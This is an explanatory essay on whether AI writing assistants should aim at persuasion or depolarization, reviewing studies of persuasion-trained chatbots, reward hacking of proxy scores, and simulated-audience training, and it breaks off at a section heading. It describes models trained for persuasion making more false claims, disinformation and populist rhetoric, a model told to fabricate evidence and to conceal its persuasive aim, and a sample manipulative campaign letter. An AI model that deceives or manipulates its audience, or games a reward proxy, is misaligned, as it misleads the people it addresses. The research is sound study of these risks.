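# Should AI systems that help communicators aim at persuasion or at depolarization?

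## What the two objectives ask of a writing assistant

AI writing assistants are language models that help people compose text. A *communicator* is anyone who uses one to address an audience, as campaigns, public agencies, newsrooms and advocacy groups do. Whoever builds or configures an assistant has to decide what counts as a good message. It could be the one that moves the most readers toward the communicator's position, or one that makes only accurate claims and does not deepen the hostility between political camps. Researchers have built systems for both aims, and the two often lead to different drafts.

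A hypothetical city plans to charge drivers £6 to enter the centre on weekday mornings. A campaigner who supports this congestion charge wants to reach people who commute by car, most of whom oppose it. She can have a model draft a letter and send it unedited. She can write the letter herself and have the model suggest edits. Or she can put a chatbot on the campaign's website to argue for the charge with visitors.

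The roles differ in whether anyone reviews the text before the audience sees it. The campaigner reads a draft before she posts it and can strike out a false claim. When the assistant edits her letter, she also worries about *fidelity*, or whether the reworded letter still says what she meant. Nobody reviews a chatbot's replies in advance, and the chatbot can adjust its argument to each answer it gets. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists this adaptability among the reasons for treating AI persuasion as a new kind of risk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

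### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person can at least in theory resist. It includes both *rational persuasion*, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and *manipulation*, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception, or instilling false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. The campaigner is persuading rationally if she shows a commuter the city's traffic forecast, but she is probably manipulating him if she hints that his neighbours will think less of him for driving.

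The word "probably" is needed because no definition of manipulation sorts every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects to accounts of that type because people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are standard examples of manipulation. Accounts that equate manipulation with trickery can explain guilt trips, which trick people into feeling more guilt than they should, but they miss nagging and peer pressure. Accounts that equate it with pressure cover those two but leave out deception that involves no pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to apply in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the health benefits of exercise and shame a client's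 body in the same session. *The Ethics of Manipulation* adds that a speaker may manipulate merely by choosing which accurate information to present. This matters for any assistant with a fact-checker, since checking each claim for accuracy would not detect that kind of manipulation.

Experiments on persuasion usually report a *persuasive effect*, the average shift in an audience's attitude toward the sender's position compared with a randomly assigned control group. If commuters who talked to the chatbot end at 36 on a 0–100 scale of support and the control group ends at 30, the effect is 6 points, regardless of how the chatbot persuaded them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour moved, in studies of 10,101 people. The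 frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the movement, so the size of a persuasive effect is poor evidence of whether a model manipulated anyone.

### Two kinds of polarization

"Depolarization" is also ambiguous. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *issue polarization*, how much people disagree over political questions, from *affective polarization*, how much political groups dislike each other. A simple measure of issue polarization is the distance between the average positions of two camps. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard survey tool for measuring affective polarization, the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the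 other party's score from that of the respondent's own party.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the campaigner's letter contains good traffic figures and a sneer at the people who oppose the charge. The commuters find the figures convincing and resent the sneer:

| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average support for the charge | 80 | 80 |
| Commuters' average support for the charge | 30 | 36 |
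| **Issue polarization** | **50** | **44** |
| Commuters' warmth toward fellow opponents | 70 | 70 |
| Commuters' warmth toward the charge's supporters | 45 | 37 |
| **Affective polarization** | **25** | **33** |

In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) gave 1,587 Americans a news story about a bitterly divided electorate, a news story about a moderate one, or a story about a television programme. Compared with people who read about a moderate electorate, those who read about a divided one took issue positions that were 4.5% less extreme but rated supporters of the other party 3.6 degrees colder. Levendusky and Malhotra suggest that the quarrelsome partisans in the story put readers off, so readers move away from those partisans' positions and like them less. However, they measured distance from the middle of the scale,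 which is only a proxy for distance between the two sides. By that measure, a country where everyone held the same strong opinion would count as extreme even though it wasn't divided.

Nationally, too, Americans came to dislike the other side more for much of the 1990s and 2000s while their positions hardly moved apart. On the thermometer measure, Iyengar and colleagues report that American affective polarization rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016, with feelings toward the other party cooling sharply after 1990. Issue divisions grew by 64% after 1988, but almost all of that growth came after 2008, according to the University of Cambridge, where Young's team works.

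Affective polarization can fall because people feel warmer toward the other camp or because they feel colder toward their own. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants who saw a member of the other camp agree with them scored 4.8 points lower on affective polarization, mostly because they felt warmer toward that camp. Their attitude polarization fell by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Participants who saw a member of their own camp disagree with them scored 3.5 points lower on affective polarization, mostly because they felt colder toward their own side. An assistant rewarded for narrowing the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two camps would be rewarded for either change.

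Whether persuasion widens or narrows issue polarization depends on whose views change. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes surveys in which AI-written policy messages most strongly affected people who already supported the policy. If a mailing to the whole city raises support for the charge from 80 to 86 among people who already favor it and from 30 to 32 among commuters, both groups have moved the campaigner's way, but the gap between them has grown from 50 to 54. A letter sent only to commuters narrows the gap if it persuades them.

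### How developers steer a model

The easiest method is the *prompt*, a written instruction that the model receives along with the task. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the campaigner can do it without a developer's help. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies for persuasion, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and heavy use of facts.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model by continuing its training on chosen examples. The same team trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment.

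Hackenburg's team trained a second model, called a *reward model*, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's belief. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This method, called best-of-N selection, changes which reply is sent but not how the chatbot writes.

*Reinforcement learning* feeds the score back into the model. The model writes a text, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring texts become more likely the next time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

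> maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the request, y is the text the model writes, and r is the score, averaged over many requests and texts. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output has drifted from the old one's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Fine-tuning on examples keeps a model close to texts that somebody selected. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples, so it can end up writing texts unlike any the scorer was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes this problem, called distribution shift, a central concern.

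Developers can use the same method for objectives other than persuasion. They can set r to predicted attitude change, a hostility score, a fact-checker's verdict, or a weighted sum of these.

### Why a high score can miss the goal

Each of these scores is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. The campaigner wants commuters to accept the charge and keep accepting it, while a reward model for persuasion predicts how far they will move a slider just after reading. The two usually go together, but hard optimization favors outputs for which they don't. Wang and colleagues explain that it pushes a model toward unusual outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where surface features such as length or a deferential tone can dominate the score.

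A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. A generator can produce three texts. Text A appears 49% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.9. Text B also appears 49% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.6. Text C appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it happens to trigger an irrelevant feature that the reward model has mistaken for quality. The proxy scores come out at 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. On ordinary output the proxy looks sound, since it ranks A above B and C hardly ever turns up. Best-of-N selection changes that, because every extra candidate is another chance for C to appear and win:

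| Candidates per message | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True quality is highest at four candidates, and at a hundred it is far worse than with no selection.

Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a large model's judgments as the ground truth and trained small reward models on them. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted drift from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, whichever is smaller. Once the data become the limit, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. By that formula, going from 10,000 comparisons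 to a million then raises the maximum gain by only about 22%. Their prompts came from general chatbot use, so the figures may not apply to political attitudes, though a model that predicts belief change probably has a limit of this kind too.

Civility scores have the same weakness. A letter that repeatedly thanks the reader but never makes its accusation would get a very good score on a hostility measure.

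### One letter, two drafts

Suppose the city's forecast is that the charge will shorten the average morning drive by 4 minutes, and by 15 on the worst road. All revenue will go to buses. Someone who drives in every working day will pay about £1,300 a year. An assistant that maximizes predicted attitude change might choose this draft:

> Get up to 15 minutes of your morning back! The city's own forecast shows faster journeys, and every penny goes into better buses. The only people fighting this are the car-park owners and a selfish few who would keep the rest of us stuck in traffic. Don't be one of them.

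An assistant with requirements for accuracy and low hostility might choose this one:

> The charge would cost you £6 a day, or about £1,300 a year if you drive in every working day. The city expects it to shorten the average drive by 4 minutes, and all the money would go into buses. We think that is worth it. Many of your neighbours disagree, some because no bus runs near them, and we are asking the council to exempt streets with no bus nearby.

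Suppose a reward model predicts a shift of 7 points from the first letter and 5 from the second, honest letter. The persuasion-maximizing assistant picks the first because its score is higher, and would pick the honest one if the scores were reversed. The other assistant rejects the first letter before comparing scores, but it can still look for the most persuasive letter among those it doesn't reject.

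Both drafts argue for the charge, rely on the city's forecast, and mention the buses. If either persuades commuters, it narrows the issue gap. Facts help both assistants, although Hackenburg's team found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The two objectives differ on particular sentences. "Up to 15 minutes" is true of one road but will mislead most readers. Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*, and a checker that tests claims one at a time will miss it. Leaving out the £1,300 is misleading in a similar way. The claim about who opposes the charge is plainly false, since most car commuters oppose it. "Selfish few" insults the people the campaigner is writing to, and "don't be one of them" is peer pressure.

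The second draft is both accurate and friendly. People often group these requirements together, but a letter can meet either one alone. Suppose that three of the councillors against the charge really have taken donations from car-park owners. A letter that gives the correct costs and then dwells on those donations is accurate, but it will probably leave both camps angrier. A letter that says "we are all neighbours here, and nobody who drives to work will be worse off" is friendly but false. So the assistant has at least three possible aims: persuasion, accuracy and depolarization. Whether the campaigner, her readers or the developer should choose among them is a separate dispute.

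Aiming at depolarization also requires choosing between narrowing the gap on the issue and warming feelings between the camps, and this choice matters a great deal to an advocate. An assistant rewarded for narrowing the issue gap can do equally well by persuading commuters to move up from 30 or the charge's own supporters to move down from 80, and the campaigner would regard the latter as sabotage. A reward for warmer feelings creates no such conflict, because supporters can stay at 80 and still think better of people who drive.

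## Training chatbots to change political attitudes

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive is by Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 language models and 707 political proposals. They count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals.

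Each participant read a proposal, for example that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated on a 0–100 scale whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. A model then argued for the proposal in a text conversation, instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then answered the three questions again, and the team compared their answers with those of a control group, most of whom had chatted with a model about a topic such as dogs or iPhones.

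A month after talking to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift, but the conversation had lost its advantage over a written message. At first, a conversation moved people by 8.8 points and a 200-word message by 6.1. A month later, the figures were 3.2 and 3.0. On these numbers, the congestion-charge campaigner would gain a good deal by using a chatbot instead of a written message the day before a vote, but hardly anything by doing so a month before.

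### How the training worked

The first experiment supplied the training data for the other two. The team built its reward model, which predicts attitude change, in these steps:

1. They cut each of the 56,283 training conversations into growing pieces: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on. Each piece became a separate training example, so the reward model learned to judge conversations that were still under way.
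2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict, from each piece, how far the person's attitude would have moved by the end.
3. They also trained it to predict whether the person gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what the person would write next, and how the person would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks made the reward model less likely to latch onto quirks of the training conversations.
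4. They then had it choose among 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment, and among 20 in the third.

Because the reward model predicts a person's attitude at the end of the conversation, it can give a high score to a reply that doesn't persuade them immediately but prepares for a later argument. For example, it might score an opening question about their commute higher than a statistic.

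The team compared this with fine-tuning on successful dialogues. To select these, they first excluded conversations with six weak models that had persuaded people less than GPT-4o's written message did. They then used a statistical formula to predict each remaining participant's final attitude from the issue and the person's starting attitude, age, party and other characteristics. If the formula predicts 45 and the participant ends at 60, the conversation scores +15. The team kept the highest-scoring quarter of conversations.

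A conversation can score high because the arguments were good or because the listener's attitude was unusually easy to change that day. A model trained to imitate the top-scoring quarter copies both kinds. Its training also includes no failures, whereas the reward model was trained on both conversations that worked and conversations that didn't.

### What the training achieved

The team tried every combination of the two methods on two open models, which anyone can download and modify. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, and Llama 3.1 405B is about fifty times larger. The table gives the persuasive effect in points:

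| | Llama 8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which is within the margin of error, and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Accuracy probably rose because most of the eligible conversations came from GPT-4o, which made fewer false claims than either Llama model.

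Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but these figures also suggest that training can improve both. If the effects simply add together, a model with both kinds of training is about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither, and its share of accurate claims is about 2.7 percentage points higher. The reward model still reduces accuracy somewhat, but imitating an accurate model raises it by more.

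The reward model increased persuasion much less on closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which only their developers can modify. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, with no measurable loss of accuracy in either. The abstract's claim that methods which increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy" is therefore slightly too strong. The team suspects that the 12 or 20 replies a closed model writes are so similar that the reward model has little to choose from. All the candidates also followed the same prompt, and the team expects larger gains from a system that could choose between a story, a statistic and a moral appeal.

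With the reward model, the small Llama was slightly more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (9.0 points versus 8.6). In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. If so, almost any campaign could use a highly persuasive chatbot. But the reward model that picked the small Llama's replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. A campaign that wanted to do without OpenAI would need its own reward model, and the study doesn't show how well a small one would work.

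### Prompts, personal data and model size

A well-chosen prompt increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did. The best of the eight prompts told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, focus on facts the user was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and avoid emotional appeals. This "information" prompt had an average persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a long stretch of listening, did worse than the basic prompt, although both have a good record among human canvassers. The team notes that these techniques may suit people better than AI, perhaps because listeners doubt that a chatbot has empathy.

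Personalization had little effect. The team gave models the participant's starting attitude and reasons, and in later experiments also facts such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But OpenAI's updates could have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so a communicator who relies on a commercial model can get a more persuasive and less accurate assistant without asking for either change.

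### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these gains come from what they call *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o extract every such claim, 466,769 in all, and had a version with web search rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted any score above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81% of the claims met.

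Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study. The team found the same pattern when it used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the software's count of claims.

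Information density explains the effect of the prompts better than that of the reward model. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt added about 8 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gain was 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.9. On the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims, for an expected gain of about 0.3 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Most of the reward model's effect must therefore come from something other than the number of claims. It may have learned which facts matter to a particular listener, or when to bring them up.

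It is also unclear whether the added facts made the models more persuasive. The team assigned prompts at random, so the information prompt did increase persuasion, but that prompt changes the tone and structure of a conversation as well as the number of facts in it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such factors separately in conversations that tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. When they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect shrank substantially, so facts and arguments do seem necessary for the full effect. When they told it to keep its replies short, which roughly halved their length, the effect held up.

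A more drastic cut did reduce persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited a chatbot to the pace of a human typist. Its replies shrank from about 294 words to about 51 and took a minute and a half to arrive. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it no longer outperformed expert human debaters. Because the replies were slower as well as shorter, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims either. The conspiracy study also dealt with questions of fact, where evidence should matter more than it does on whether drivers ought to pay £6.

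### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt asks for "facts" and "evidence", yet it made models less accurate. How much less depended heavily on the model. These figures from the third experiment compare the information prompt with the other seven:

| | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Fall in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.9 | 5 |
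| GPT-4.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Grok-3 | 2.8 | 28 |

GPT-4.5 lost two percentage points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained, and Grok-3 lost ten. Because this tradeoff varies by model, a communicator could reduce the loss of accuracy by choosing a different model.

In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. That understates the change, because the model also made many more claims, over 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Someone talking to it therefore received roughly 15 accurate claims instead of 8, and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

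To find out how persuasive a chatbot could be under the most favorable conditions, the team trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the choice of language model, prompt, training method and personalization. They then picked the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The actual effect in these conversations averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The selected conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1 claims and 29.7% for the selected conversations.)

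Participants who initially opposed the proposal moved more than the rest, shifting 15.2 points on average and 26.1 in the most persuasive conditions. A chatbot that argued for a policy with everyone would therefore tend to reduce issue polarization by bringing opponents closer to supporters. The team did not ask participants how they felt about people on the other side, so the effect on affective polarization is unknown.

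### Do the false claims do the persuading?

If these chatbots persuade because they make false claims, a communicator has to choose between persuasion and accuracy. But if the false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, she may be able to remove them and keep most of the persuasive effect. The team tested this in two ways.

In the second experiment, researchers told Llama 405B to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would be more persuasive than the truth. This lowered the persuasive effect by 0.73 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference is within the margin of error, which allows for a gain of at most about 0.3 points. The model barely followed the instruction. About a quarter of its claims were already inaccurate under the ordinary prompt, and the instruction raised that share by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that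 permission to lie didn't help this model persuade people, but it is little evidence of how persuasive a model that lied well and often could be.

For the second test, the team compared all the conditions in each experiment and estimated how attitude change varied with the total number of claims and with the number of inaccurate ones:

| | One more claim (points) | Extra effect if that claim is inaccurate (points) |
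|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 issues | +1.21 | −3.45 |
| First experiment, 697 issues | +0.43 | −0.20 (within margin of error) |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | −0.35 (within margin of error) |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | −0.30 |

In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with 0.01 more. Inaccurate claims have no advantage over accurate ones in any of the four rows.

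The first row overstates how much mistakes reduce persuasion because it includes very small models, such as one that got only 40% of its claims right and moved people by 1.2 points. Weak models make more mistakes and also argue badly, so the row doesn't show that each mistake reduced persuasion by 3.45 points. The third experiment is more informative because it used only advanced models, though the least accurate one, Grok-3, may have been less persuasive for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

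Neither test is strong by itself, but their results agree, and falsehood could be a by-product for a simple reason. A model can draw on a limited number of solid facts about, say, zero-hours contracts. When prompted for a steady supply of new and surprising evidence, it probably runs out of those facts and starts generating unsupported claims.

### What this implies for an accurate persuader

These results allow a rough estimate of how much an accuracy constraint would reduce persuasion. Suppose a developer deletes the seven or so false claims from each of the most persuasive conversations. If false claims contribute nothing, as in the third experiment, the persuasive effect stays at 15.9 points. If they contribute as much as any other claim, at 0.30 points each, the effect falls by about 2 points, to just under 14, which is still well above the 9.4 points of the average conversation. This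 estimate assumes that each claim persuades independently, so it would understate the reduction wherever a whole argument rests on one false statistic. Experiments that tell a persuasive model to use only true claims can measure the reduction more directly.

The system could enforce accuracy when the reward model selects a reply. It already writes 12 replies and discards 11, so it could first reject every reply that contains a false claim and then send the most persuasive of the rest. In the most persuasive conversations, a reply contained about three claims. If 30% of claims are false and errors occur at random, about a third of replies contain no false claims, which leaves about four of the 12 to choose from.

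A filter that rejects candidate replies containing false claims would sometimes reject them all, because candidates from the same model often repeat the same error. It would also favor replies that make few claims, since they have fewer chances to be wrong, and so remove some of the information that makes the chatbot persuasive. Correcting the false claim and keeping the rest of the reply avoids this. Both approaches need a fact-checker that is reliable and fast enough to run while someone waits for an answer.

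### Do the results hold for newer models?

The most recent models in the study date from early 2025. The finding that people respond to relevant facts is partly about people, so it should still hold for newer models. The error rates are specific to the models tested and may already be out of date.

The later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the information prompt to AI models, some as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first two of these experiments, AI moved attitudes by 13 to 14 points, compared with an average of 10.6 for the same strategy in the earlier study. Newer models may explain only part of the increase, because the later experiments used ten issues that champion debaters had picked as the easiest to argue.

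The information prompt may not be the best choice for every new model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with a plain prompt on two measures of persuasion. On both measures, the estimates for Claude and Grok were higher with the information prompt, while those for GPT were lower. On one measure, GPT scored 0.110 with the information prompt and 0.204 with the plain one. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Some newer models may also already argue with facts without being told to, so the prompt would add little.

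Accuracy is harder to predict. Among the open models that the team trained identically, larger ones made fewer false claims, which suggests that accuracy should improve as models advance. But the commercial models did not follow that pattern. In the third experiment, 89% of claims by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 81% for the larger GPT-4.5 and 69% for Grok-3. GPT-4.5 had scored only 70% in the second experiment, which had nearly the same design. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the same checking method, adds that scores can differ between studies because the information available online has changed. A communicator therefore can't assume that 30% of a current model's claims would be false when it is pushed to persuade, or that the problem has gone away. She would have to test the model and prompt she plans to use.

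## Training message writers on simulated audiences

Hackenburg's team trained its reward model on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which few campaigns could pay for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a cheaper, simulated audience. One language model played the customers, voters and social media users, and they trained a second to write messages that this audience preferred. Each training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

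The writers were two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. Their prompts included instructions to be compelling but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

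GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 film characters, drawn from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two versions of a message, wrote down its thoughts and picked one version.

### How the writers learned

El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the version that most characters preferred, discards the other, and trains the writer to reproduce the winner. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is:

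> L(RFT) = − E[ log π( m* | a ) ]

Here, a is the source text, m* is the winning message together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability the model assigns to m*. E is the average over all sources. Lowering the loss makes winning messages more likely. A message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0, and the writer learns nothing about why the other version lost.

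The second method, *text feedback*, adds the characters' thoughts:

> L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ · E[ Σ log π( tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂ ) ]

The new term covers tᵢ, the thoughts of character i about the two messages m₁ and m₂, summed over all 20 characters. El and Zou set its weight, λ, to 1. The model that writes the messages therefore also learns to predict how each character would react to them. If shoppers keep asking what a watch case is made of, the model may learn to mention the material. In one test, the model trained this way described a case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

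### What changed after training

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version. A 50% win rate would mean training had made no difference. In elections, the trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9% of the time, and on social media between 52.4% and 57.5%. In sales, Llama won about 56% of the time, while Qwen barely improved, winning 50.1% with rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% with text feedback.

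GPT-4o checked every message for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets:

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
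| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

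The rate rose under both methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell. Relative figures can make small changes look large. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 15 sales pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. Its 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is more substantial, at about 49 posts instead of 17.

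The abstract's headline figures also need care because two of the three sets combine results from different training runs. For sales, the 6.3% increase comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, for which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the abstract understates the first harm and overstates the second. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

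The abstract also reports gains in percentage points but harms as relative changes. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, 6.3 percentage points above a tie. There were no actual purchases. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is a rise of 0.32 percentage points.

### How much of this is noise?

El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The writers' average gains were mostly larger than with the film-character audience, but harmful content rose in fewer comparisons, 13 of 20 rather than 18. On average, disinformation in campaign speeches did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

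This second round also measured the untrained models again, which shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. GPT-4o flagged disinformation in 7.8% of the untrained Llama's social media posts in the first round and 5.9% in the second, and populist language in 23.0% and then 20.9% of its speeches. Differences of about two points can therefore arise without any training. Every increase in the table is smaller than that, except those in Qwen's populist language and its social media disinformation.

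Populist language rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, which is unlikely to be chance. Misrepresentation in sales rose just as consistently, though the numbers are tiny. The evidence for the other harms is weaker.

The labels are also broader than what GPT-4o checked. It counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model writing the message remembered from elsewhere but miss a false claim without a number. GPT-4o applied these definitions fairly well, agreeing with El and Zou's hand labels on 88 of 100 messages, so the definitions are the bigger problem.

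### Populist language and real voters

The result for populist language is the most relevant to polarization. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, its speech accused the "radical progressive left" of an assault on it. Such a sentence could well make readers on both sides more hostile, but El and Zou did not measure how readers felt.

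GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". *Populism Meets AI* (2025) argues that measuring populism requires attention to subtle cues rather than a fixed vocabulary, because populist ideas can accompany very different positions. A list of phrases also can't distinguish a model that adds populism from one that repeats populism already in a biography. The untrained models' rates of about 25% suggest that many of the biographies already contained such language.

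Real voters might not have rewarded the change. In *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025) showed about 9,000 people in Britain an argument from a hypothetical candidate, randomly varying whether it praised "the people" and condemned "the elites". On average, populist arguments made people rate the candidate lower and were no better than ordinary ones at changing their views on the issue. But people with strong populist attitudes did not rate the candidate lower, and people already inclined to support the candidate were more persuaded by a populist argument than by an ordinary one.

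A writer trained on a cross-section of British voters might therefore learn to avoid populism, while one trained on a party's own supporters might learn to use more of it. Likewise, if the congestion-charge campaigner trains an assistant on simulated supporters of the charge, it will learn what they like to hear about drivers.

### Did the harmful content win the contests?

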